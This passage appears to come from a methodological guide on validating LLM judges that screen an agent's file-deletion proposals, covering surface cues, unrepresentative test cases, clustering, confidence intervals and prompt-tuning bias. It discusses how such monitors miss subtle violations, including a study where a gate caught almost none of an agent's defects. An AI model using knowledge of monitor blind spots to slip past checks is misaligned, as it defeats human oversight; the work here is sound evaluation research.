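The range of 55% to 67% covers only four of the sets, because HelpSteer2 has ratings of single responses and no pairs. Guessing would give 50%. MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and people may prefer longer answers, so some of its 67.4% may reflect that preference rather than a fault in the set.

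Chen and colleagues conclude that these sets look sound when a predictor sees one response at a time but leak the answer when it sees pairs. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast, which comes largely from comparing kappa in one case with raw accuracy in the other. On the same scale, RewardBench and RM-Bench leak more through single responses than through pairs. Chen and colleagues are right that researchers should run the baseline in the format the judge uses, which means single cases for a judge that sees one proposal at a time.

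RewardBench also shows that trying to control a cue can reverse it instead of removing it. Because many models prefer longer answers, the developers designed the set so that the better answer would be similar in length or shorter, according to *RewardBench* (2024). Chen and colleagues found that the better answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

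Deleting suspicious cases can have the same effect. Gururangan and colleagues note that if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. Namjoo and colleagues avoid this by refitting their classifier after each pair they remove. They brought the classifier's accuracy on TruthfulQA close to chance, but kept only 476 of the 790 pairs. A study with forty cases would have too few left after losses on that scale.

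Balancing the cue across the classes is a better fix for a small set. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words and marks the words that might trigger a refusal. RM-Bench rewrites both answers in several styles, which is probably why it leaks the answer least in pairs, but the rewriting also produced many of the set's wrong labels.

In the forty-case study, the researchers can put "urgent" in all four cases of a template or in none. The word will then appear equally often in both classes, and the set will still include some urgent requests. After editing the cases, they need to recount the words and recheck the labels before running the judge again.

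## Comparing the cases with real proposals

Researchers can remove every surface cue from the forty cases and still have a set that is easier than the company's real requests. A real proposal might look like this:

> Leila Haddad asks the agent to make room in the shared finance folder before the auditors come on Thursday. She adds that Tom "was fine with clearing out the old stuff". The folder holds 61 files, and the file store lists "finance-team" as the owner of most of them. The agent proposes to delete 14 files, including travel-costs-2023.xlsx.

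The constructed version named one file and one owner, and quoted the owner's message. In this proposal, the judge has to notice that Tom's agreement is second-hand, that it doesn't say which files he meant, and that he may not own them all. Most readers would still call the proposal a violation, since the agent has seen no written agreement from anyone, but they would take longer to decide.

Authors tend to write the clear version because they start from the rule. They include the facts that matter under the rule and leave out the auditors and the other 60 files. They also want labels that nobody can dispute, which are easiest to get by stating every relevant fact. Leila wants fewer files in the folder, and she may not know which facts are relevant.

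### Why tests look better on clear cases

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if it is studied in too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which had seemed promising but then disappointed doctors. The problem became known as spectrum bias. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "spectrum effect" because they regard variation in a test's performance between groups of patients as normal.

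Many diseases are a matter of degree, and every measurement has some error, so a test most often misclassifies people close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the population with many people near the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, where the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. They also suggest that a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or there with somebody who is, while the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

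The risk is greatest when researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. It raises the same concern about AI systems that read medical images. A researcher who writes 20 violations and then 20 acceptable requests uses the same design. Paired edits help with the controls, because an acceptable case that differs from a violation by one word is a near miss, but both cases in a pair may still state every fact plainly.

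Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect across 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group gave ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

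A threefold drop in the odds ratio means a smaller change in the judge's error rate. In the forty-case study, the ratio is (19/1) ÷ (1/19), or 361. Dividing it by 3 gives about 120, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 92% each if both fall equally. The judge would then make about 8 errors per hundred cases instead of 5. This is only an illustration, because the factor of 3 is an average over medical tests and isn't suitable for correcting a judge's score.

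The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) left out four studies with separate control groups and found about the same accuracy in the remaining five, although the interval for their sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a review of systems that detect a disease of the hip, sensitivity was lower in eight studies with healthy controls (89%) than in four studies whose controls had other diseases (95%). Those studies tested different systems on different patients, so the harder controls probably didn't cause the better results. Still, a researcher can't assume that constructed cases inflate a score by a known amount, or at all, and has to compare them with real ones.

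One flaw in the medical comparison is that a patient near the cut-off has a mild form of the disease, while a deletion that breaks the rule in a subtle way still breaks it completely. A proposal can be hard to judge because it lies near the edge of the rule, like Tom's thumbs-up, and careful readers may dispute its label. It can also be hard because the decisive fact is buried among 14 files and six messages, but everyone who finds that fact will agree on the label. A test set needs plenty of buried facts, which are safer to add than borderline proposals because they make a case harder without making its label doubtful.

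### What subtle violations do to sensitivity

Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of violation in a set. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the violations and the judge flags a share *s*ₖ of them, then

sensitivity = Σ *w*ₖ · *s*ₖ.

Suppose the judge flags 95% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones, and that 70% of real violations are subtle. Its sensitivity on real violations is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.635.

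The judge would miss about 36 of 100 real violations. If all 20 violating cases in the study were blatant, the estimate from the study would have been 5. The miss rate depends heavily on the proportion of violations that are blatant.

| Share of real violations that are subtle | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the company needs a sensitivity of at least 80%, at most a third of real violations can be subtle. The researchers can't estimate that share from their own cases, because they chose how many of those would be subtle.

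Specificity works the same way. If the judge passes 95% of routine acceptable requests but only 75% of unusual ones, and 40% of real acceptable requests are unusual, its specificity is 87%.

Gaps of this kind occur with human judges too. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews research on police officers trained to recognise drug use. In a laboratory study, for every drug given at more than one dose, the officers were worse at spotting people who had taken the lower dose. The study emphasised the results for high doses, which were three and six times the usual prescription.

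### Comparing coverage

If the agent is already running, the researchers can draw a random sample from everything it has proposed. If they take only the proposals that somebody flagged or complained about, they get the ones that were easy to notice. The review of police studies describes a field study with this fault. The study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired, and only if the impairment was apparent on a brief examination.

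The researchers then read the sample and list how the proposals differ. Length is the easiest feature to measure. They should also record which facts are missing, how many files and steps a proposal involves, and how far back in the conversation the decisive fact appears. Some requests have mixed motives, such as one from a colleague who wants to free up space but also wants to get rid of an embarrassing draft. Her motives don't affect the correct verdict under the deletion rule, but they change how the request reads.

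The next step is to count each feature in both sets. In this invented comparison, 10% of the forty cases is one template.

| Feature | 100 real proposals | Forty cases |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 words | 46% | 0% |
| More than one file | 57% | 0% |
| Owner not stated | 31% | 0% |
| Permission second-hand or implied | 22% | 10% |
| Decisive fact several messages back | 18% | 0% |
| Mixed motives | 9% | 10% |

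The kinds of case missing from the set matter most, because researchers can't give them more weight in the average, as they can with kinds that have too few cases. Here nobody has tested the judge on a proposal to delete several files, although more than half of real proposals are of that kind.

Forty cases can't cover all 64 combinations of even six yes-or-no features. The researchers might keep six of the ten templates and rebuild the other four from real proposals with the names changed, starting with the most common combinations. They should rebuild templates in both classes, so that length doesn't become a cue to the class.

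Violations are rare, so a random sample of 100 real proposals may contain two or three of them, or none. The sample therefore describes acceptable requests well but leaves a serious gap in coverage of violations. Records of past incidents can fill some of that gap, but they contain only violations that somebody noticed, so the subtle ones are probably still missing.

The researchers should also grade the difficulty of each case before the judge runs, for example by counting how many of the listed features the case has. They can then report the judge's score for each grade. If they wait and call a case hard because the judge got it wrong, the judge will do badly on hard cases by definition. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers to describe how severe the disease was among the participants and how accuracy varied between subgroups.

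Suppose the judge flags all 14 plain violations in the test set and 5 of the 6 hard ones, for a sensitivity of 19/20, or 95%. If 70% of real violations are hard, the weighted sensitivity is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 5/6, or 88%. A rate based on six cases is very rough, but reporting the plain and hard rates separately lets readers apply their own estimate of how many real violations are hard.

### When no real proposals exist

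Before launch, there may be no real proposals to sample. The company might have records of the work the agent will take over, such as old emails asking the IT department to delete files. These show how people word their requests and which facts they leave out, although people may write differently to an agent. The company can also let the agent propose deletions for a few weeks without carrying them out.

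If neither is possible, the researchers can ask staff to write the requests. The researchers should give them a situation, such as a full folder before an audit, without mentioning the rule or the class of request they hope to get, and label the requests afterwards. Some requests will be violations because the writer never thought about ownership, as probably happens with many real violations.

Another method is to give acceptable cases the same difficulties as violating ones. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write pairs of conversations about a source document, with one flaw in one conversation of each pair. If the flaw was a made-up answer to a question that the document couldn't settle, the user in the sound conversation also asked an unanswerable question, but the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The users' behaviour also varied, with some focused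 and others sceptical, misinformed or vague. For the deletion rule, an acceptable case might have a pushy colleague, a long history and three files, with the owner's written agreement to delete all three.

None of these methods shows how common each kind of proposal will be. The researchers can report the score for each grade of difficulty and the range these scores imply, which is 50% to 95% in the example above. Medical researchers make a similar compromise. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, write that researchers should generally recruit cases and controls separately only for the very first evaluation of a test. But they did so themselves in a study of hearing tests for children starting school, because so few of the children had the condition. A judge study without real proposals is also a first evaluation, and the researchers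 should repeat it once the agent has produced some.

### A judge that caught one problem in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. Customers fill a cart over several messages, and the agent must not place the order until they explicitly confirm it. An LLM judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. A separate pass-or-fail check, the gate, decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. Reviewers then read the full transcripts and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

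In one batch, the system had caught 2 of the 9 patterns the reviewers found (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate had flagged none of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues put the overall rate at about 18%, but treat it as a rough estimate because the batches counted different things.

These figures describe the gate more than the judge. The gate ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all of them. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or the confirmation step. The judge had no category for such faults and scored 113 of them under brand voice. The two catches in the first batch are puzzling because its conversations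 are numbered within the batch of 100, where the gate flagged nothing. The catches probably came from a log of the judge's low scores.

The notes don't measure the judge's sensitivity either, because nobody matched them to the defects that the reviewers confirmed. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and at least one annotator found a defect in 16 of them (20%). The judge's notes covered 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two samples are comparable, nearly two-thirds of the notes concern conversations in which neither annotator would have found a defect, so many may be false alarms.

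The human labels are uncertain too. One annotator flagged 15 of the 80 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common (kappa 0.61, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.83), so the second missed nearly half of what the first found. A single analyst identified all 23 defects in the batch of 100. Label errors can make the gap between humans and the judge look too small or too large. A missed defect makes the system look better and the gap smaller, which Zhang and colleagues argue is the only possible effect. But a false defect counts as a miss by the system, which makes the gap look larger. Reviewers do report false defects. In a third batch they raised 147 suspected issues, of which a second check confirmed 85 and rejected 22. Either kind of error could change the catch rate of 2 of 9, but not that of 0 of 23, because a gate that flags nothing catches nothing whatever the labels are.

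Although the agent was deployed, the conversations came from a program rather than customers. The program combined one of 34 scenario types with a language, a customer type and a length of five to nine turns. This produced situations that people writing short cases would probably leave out. In one, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then writes "ok cool, just confirm my order", so the judge has to look back three turns to find the order.

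But the program also determined how common each situation was. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it produced too many problems that spread over several turns, and they expect the gate to catch relatively more with real customers. That expectation conflicts with their own account of the gate, which did not flag quality problems of any kind. Real traffic might change how many problems the judge detects, but the gate would still let them through.

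### How the choice of past cases changed an effect

In the approval study by Yao and colleagues, the figures given earlier for near-copies of a request and for near-copies of a different request came from separate experiments. A further experiment compared the two directly by showing each of the 65 requests with both kinds of past case in the same run.

| Past cases shown | Rise in approvals when their recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve" | 95% interval |
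|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | 42.7 points | 31.5 to 53.4 |
| Near-copies of another request | 9.0 points | 0.0 to 16.5 |

The model, the policies and the requests were the same in both rows. Testing only near-copies would have given an effect almost five times as large as testing only the other cases. The two sets of past cases also differed in their facts and in the rules they relied on, so the experiment doesn't show that similarity alone caused the difference.

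A second effect barely depended on the choice. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, the model approved less often if their facts favoured approval than if they favoured denial. For example, a request with three hours of play may look weak next to three others with under two hours. This effect was 29.0 points with near-copies and 22.3 points with another request's cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have been hard to predict which of the two effects would shrink.

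An operator who wants to apply the first result needs to know how often a search of past decisions returns a near-copy. If a share *w* of requests get near-copies, and the two measured values hold, the average effect on borderline requests is 9.0 + 33.7*w* points. That is about 12 points if one request in ten gets near-copies and 26 points if half do. Yao and colleagues ran a keyword search in another experiment, and 96 of the 102 cases it returned for borderline requests were near-copies. But they had filled the database largely with near-copies, so that rate is weak evidence of how often a search of a real archive would return them.

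### Cases chosen because a model struggles

Researchers who worry that their cases are too easy can make the opposite error and keep only the hard ones. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary proposals and 60% of hard ones, and that one real proposal in ten is hard. Its accuracy in use would be about 92%, but it would score 60% on a set of only hard cases.

Yao and colleagues kept a request only if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in one, two or three of four tries. They had good reason to, because they wanted to see how past cases affect decisions that could go either way. The case author had written all 310 candidates to be borderline, but the model's decisions varied on only 65 of them. An author's judgment is therefore a poor guide to which requests will be borderline for a particular model.

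Models also differ in how many requests are close calls. By the same standard, only 14 of the 65 requests were close calls for GPT-5.6 Luna. The selection of requests also affected the result. In a test with another request's past cases, the recorded decisions had no measurable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied without past cases (−0.3 points), but moved approval by 13.1 points on those where its decisions varied.

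Four tries are also a noisy test. A request that the model approves 90% of the time has a 34% chance of getting mixed decisions in four tries and so being classed as borderline. Yao and colleagues avoided the main danger by measuring their effects on new decisions. If researchers instead pick the cases that a judge failed and report its score from that same run, they count chance failures as a lack of ability. Comparing that score with a second judge's would also be unfair, because nobody picked the cases that the second judge failed.

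Hard cases are also more likely to have wrong labels. Tang and colleagues ran 21 judges on their pairs of conversations and estimated a strength θⱼ for each judge and a difficulty θ_q for each pair, so that the judge's chance of success was

θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q).

To succeed, a judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. The authors then checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs on which the judges disagreed. They found that 17 (14%) had a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest pairs. They removed these 17 and the hardest 5% of the pairs from the published set.

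Part of this link between difficulty and mislabelling follows from how Tang and colleagues measured difficulty. When a judge evaluates a mislabelled pair correctly, it is marked wrong, which raises the pair's difficulty rating. They also found that a small model trained on the hardest fifth of pairs scored less than half as high as one trained on the easiest three-fifths. They attribute this to wrong labels, but hard pairs with correct labels might also be poor training material for a small model.

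Removing the hardest 5% of pairs probably left many faulty ones in place. If the 583 unchecked pairs had the same fault rate as the sample, about 83 of them were faulty, and the cut removed only 34 pairs in all. The cut hardly changed the ranking of the judges, so these faults may matter little when comparing judges. They matter more for absolute scores, because a judge that makes no mistakes will score 86% if 14% of the labels are wrong.

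The same cut would invalidate the result of the forty-case study. With only one judge, the hardest cases are the ones it got wrong. Cutting 5% of the forty cases would remove both of the judge's errors, and the researchers would report a score of 38 out of 38.

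## How much evidence forty cases contain

Even if the forty cases are realistic, their wording doesn't hint at the correct answers and nobody disputes the labels, the 95% score depends on only two errors. One more error would have lowered it to 92.5%, and one fewer would have raised it to 97.5%. Another forty cases of the same kind could easily have produced either score.

### The interval around 38 of 40

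A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated studies, captures the true rate 95% of the time. Here the true rate is the share the judge would get right in an endless supply of similar cases. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a judge gets 38 of 40 cases right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 83.5% to 98.6%. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one case in six to about one in seventy.

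The rates for each class are even less certain because each comes from twenty cases. The judge wrongly flagged 1 of 20 acceptable proposals, which gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of 0.1% to 25% for the false-positive rate. In a month with 1,000 acceptable proposals, the company could expect between one and about 250 false alarms, so any estimate of the judge's precision is also uncertain.

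These calculations treat the cases as a random sample from a larger population, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls a super-population. For hand-written cases, the closest equivalent is the other cases the same people would have written. The interval therefore doesn't account for any difference between their cases and real proposals.

### Where the usual formula fails

Many researchers use a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. For 38 of 40, it gives 88% to 102%, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 40 of 40, it gives 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, although a judge with a true accuracy of 95% gets all forty right 13% of the time. The Wilson interval for 40 of 40 is 91% to 100%.

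The Wilson interval works better because it accounts for how much scores would vary at each possible true rate. The simpler formula estimates that variation from the observed rate alone, which makes scores look much less variable than they are when the observed rate is near 100%.

Miller recommended the simpler formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere from 0 to 100% and found that even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones.

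*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested more methods for evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The simulations for right-or-wrong results used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

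| Method | 15 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple normal formula | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed cases and measures how much the score varies. Many researchers use it when they distrust formulas, but it fails here for the same reason as the normal formula. Forty correct verdicts contain no errors to resample, so every new sample also scores 100%.

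The averages in the table depend on which rates Arawjo included, and extreme rates lower those averages. The normal formula did better on samples from real benchmarks, where its intervals contained the true rate 85% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 30. But a good judge should have an extreme rate, and the formula is least reliable at extreme rates. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals, and evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Exact intervals were wider than necessary, with average coverage of about 98%. That can be acceptable for a false-positive rate if underestimating it would be harmful.

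### Four cases from one template

The Wilson interval also assumes that the cases are independent. But if the judge misreads the chat format in one template, it may get several of that template's four cases wrong. The within-template correlation, *r*, is the correlation between the judge's results, right or wrong, on two cases from the same template. At *r* = 0, sharing a template doesn't reduce the evidence the cases provide. At *r* = 1, the judge gets all of a template's cases right or all of them wrong, so the last three provide no evidence beyond the first.

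With *m* cases per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

For *m* = 4 and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so forty cases contain about as much information as 40/2.5 = 16 independent ones. The 0.5 is an assumption, and values measured on public benchmarks vary widely.

| *r* | Source of the value | Equivalent independent cases | Wilson interval for 95% |
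|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 40 | 84% to 99% |
| 0.04 | Coding tasks from the same repository | 36 | 83% to 99% |
| 0.5 | Assumed | 16 | 73% to 99% |
| 0.74 | Variants of the same maths problem | 12 | 69% to 99% |

If the company needs an accuracy of at least 80%, the first two rows support the judge and the last two do not.

The two measured values come from Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The maths problems are from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of variants made by changing the details of school problems. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small maths model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score in only 51% of the draws from 10 templates. Widening them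 by the square root of the design effect, with *r* estimated from other problems, raised this to about 93%.

The simple design effect still underestimated the increase in spread, predicting a factor of 2.8 where Qiu measured 3.5. The draws from 100 templates had used up much of the pool, so they resembled each other more than draws from an unlimited supply would. The forty-case study doesn't have this complication, but its *r* could be any value in the table. Qiu warns that *r* is specific to a model and benchmark, so researchers can't assume that 0.74 applies to other studies.

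Researchers can't estimate *r* from two errors either. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the judge's deviations from its average within each template, then squares each sum. If the two errors fall in different templates, this gives 3.2 points, slightly less than the 3.4 points from the formula that ignores templates. If both fall in one template, it gives 4.7 points, so moving a single error can raise the standard error by almost half. Resampling whole templates has the same weakness, and in Qiu's test with 10 templates, such intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time. Researchers can get a better estimate of *r* from earlier judges' results on similar cases. Otherwise, they can report the interval for several values of *r*, as in the table.

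Each template has two acceptable and two unacceptable cases, so a judge that loses track of a template and accepts all four gets two right and two wrong. This lowers *r* for overall accuracy, even though both errors have the same cause. Sensitivity and specificity each use only one class, so it is safer to allow for clustering in each separately. At *r* = 0.5, the design effect for specificity is 1.5, and the twenty acceptable cases count as about 13. The interval for a specificity of 95% is then 71% to 99%.

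Adding more variants of each template helps little. Doubling the study to eight cases per template would raise the equivalent number only from 16 to 18, and no number of variants could raise it above 10/*r*, or 20. Adding ten new templates with four cases each would raise it to 32.

In Zhu's study of a judge that marked science answers, clustering widened the confidence interval around the judge's error rate. The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, or 4.72%. If the verdicts were independent, the interval would be roughly 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu resampled the 13 questions instead and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%, about as precise as one from 375 independent verdicts. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

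### Running the judge again

LLM judges often generate text with some randomness, so the same case can get a different verdict each time. Running the judge five times on each of the forty cases produces 200 verdicts. If 190 are right and the researchers treat all 200 as independent, they get an interval of 91% to 97% for the judge's accuracy. That interval is far too narrow, because the set still contains only forty cases. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way.

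Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts. If *V* is the variance between cases in the judge's chance of being right, and *W* is the average variance between repeated verdicts on the same case, then with *K* runs on each of *n* independent cases the variance of the score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs reduce only the second part, *W*. Two judges that both average 38 of 40 can differ greatly in *W*. One might always be right on the same 38 cases and always wrong on the other two. *W* is then zero, and a second run only repeats the first. The other might always be right on 36 cases and be right half the time on the remaining four. For that judge, five runs reduce the total variance by 42%, the same reduction as adding 29 cases. Even unlimited runs on the 40 cases would reduce it no further than a single run on 84 cases would.

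The design effect gives the same answers if *r* is the correlation between two verdicts on the same case. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on a code benchmark. At those values, five runs on each of forty cases would give as much information as 42 to 60 cases run once each. A judge's correlation may differ, since choosing between two verdicts is much simpler than writing code.

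Repeated runs still help find the cases where the judge's verdict changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges 50 times per question and found that majority voting brought diminishing returns beyond about 20 runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes another statistics library, warns that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. It also links repeated sampling to Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be three times the usual ones. Miller's figure, however, comes from clustering among reading questions that share a passage, which is similar to the problem with the templates.

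Miller advises against making a judge consistent by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, unless the judge will run that way in use. At zero, a judge that flags a violation 60% of the time might flag it every time, and one that flags it 40% of the time might never flag it. The verdicts become repeatable, but the differences between cases grow. In one of Miller's examples, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between cases triples.

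*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that the chosen temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the judge. Temperature hardly affected how strict each judge was on average. The audit concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If the judge misunderstands what counts as written agreement, five runs will repeat the misunderstanding. Similarly, Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt don't show whether the verdicts depend on its wording. Researchers have to vary the wording to test that.

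### Choosing the prompt on the test cases

Suppose the researchers try ten versions of the prompt on the forty cases and keep the best. All ten have a true accuracy of 85%, so the choice doesn't affect how well the judge works. But some will score above 85% and some below by chance, and the researchers will keep the one that happened to score highest.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. When the selection cases are new, the best-scoring candidate overstates its true gain by an average of

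(1 − *h*²) · *σ* · *κ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured results, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and *κ* is the average highest value among draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per candidate. For ten candidates, *κ* is 1.54. The ten prompts are equally good, so *h*² is 0, and *σ* is √(0.85 × 0.15/40), or 5.6 points. The expected overstatement is 8.7 points, which raises the average top score from 85% to nearly 94%. The exact binomial calculation gives 93%.

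A single prompt with a true accuracy of 85% has a 5% chance of scoring 38 or more out of 40, and the chance that at least one of the ten prompts does so is 39%. The reported 95% could easily come from an 85% judge and some prompt tuning.

This calculation assumes that the prompts make independent errors. Ten prompts for the same model will probably fail on many of the same cases, so choosing the best one inflates its score less. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best of them should score about 91%.

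Changing the prompt step by step doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a new sentence in the prompt lowers the true accuracy by 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points. If the researchers keep the sentence only when the score goes up, they will reject it 84% of the time. When they keep it, it will appear to have raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

Trying many prompts on the same cases inflates the score, so researchers should tune on one set of cases and test once on another. They should split the cases by template, because a prompt tuned on three cases from a template has an advantage on the fourth. Using four templates for tuning leaves 24 cases for the test, which makes the interval wider. If the researchers then revise the prompt in response to the test result, those 24 cases become tuning cases too.

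### Comparing two judges

The rival judge mentioned at the start gets 34 of the same forty cases right, against 38 for the first. Most of the cases provide no evidence about which judge is better, even though the 10-point lead looks substantial.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| First judge wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

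The judges had the same result on 34 cases. Of the six on which they differed, the first judge won five. If the two were equally good, each of these six would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur with probability

2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ = 0.22.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends the mid-*p* version, which is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.13, which is still weak evidence. For the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which here runs from 3 points in the rival's favour to 22 points in the first judge's favour. In the simulations, this method's worst-case coverage was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results.

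Comparing the two totals as if the judges had seen different cases wastes information. Miller shows that pairing the results reduces the variance whenever the judges tend to find the same cases hard. But pairing doesn't make up for having few disagreements. If the judges disagree on six cases, only a 6-to-0 split reaches the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. By Miller's sample-size formula, if the weaker judge wins on only one case in forty, a study of this size needs a true difference of about 20 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a less extreme example from Miller, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions.

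Templates cause the same problem for the test as for the interval. If the first judge's five wins all come from two templates, they may reflect two differences between the judges rather than five.

### Showing that an error is rare

Some claims need far more cases, and a better interval cannot make up for the shortage. Suppose the company will use the judge only if its false-positive rate is below 1%. By the same calculation as for the twenty confirmed labels, a judge with no false positives on 20 independent acceptable cases could still have a rate as high as 14%. The upper bound falls below 1% only at 299 error-free cases. As a rule of thumb, the bound is about 3/*n* for *n* error-free cases. A single false positive raises the requirement to about 473 cases. Three hundred variants of ten templates would not be enough, because they may all lack whatever causes the false positives.

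### Using the judge's verdicts as data

When a judge scores well in validation, researchers may use it to label thousands of new items and then run statistical tests on its verdicts. Arawjo warns against doing this without a correction.

Suppose two agents break the deletion rule equally often, in 10% of their proposals. The judge catches 95% of violations by either agent, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's acceptable proposals and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer explanations. It will flag 14.0% of the first agent's proposals and 16.7% of the second's. With 10,000 proposals from each, this difference is more than five standard errors from zero, although the agents are equally safe. Collecting more verdicts would not remove the judge's bias, and it would make the difference between the agents look more certain.

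In Arawjo's simulations, high agreement with people did not prevent false findings. On rating scales, the risk was highest for several measures when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, a level many papers would call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

The correction Arawjo uses, prediction-powered inference, needs people to label a random sample of the items. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample. The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels for this. The forty cases can't serve as that sample, because the researchers wrote them instead of drawing them at random from the agents' proposals. A judge that scored 40 out of 40 on them could still have a different error rate for each agent.

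### What forty cases can settle

Forty cases are enough when the effect is large. A judge that guessed would get 38 or more right in fewer than one in a billion studies. Even if the forty cases are equivalent to only 16 independent ones, the lower end of the interval is 73%, well above chance. In the approval study by Yao and colleagues, 65 requests were enough to establish that the decisions recorded with near-identical past cases had a 42.7-point effect.

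A single confirmed error proves that the judge can fail, but the chance of finding one depends on how common the failure is. If the judge misses one violation in ten, twenty independent violating cases have an 88% chance of including at least one miss. If it misses one in a hundred, the chance is 18%, so most studies of this size would report a sensitivity of 100%.

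## From a balanced test set to performance in deployment

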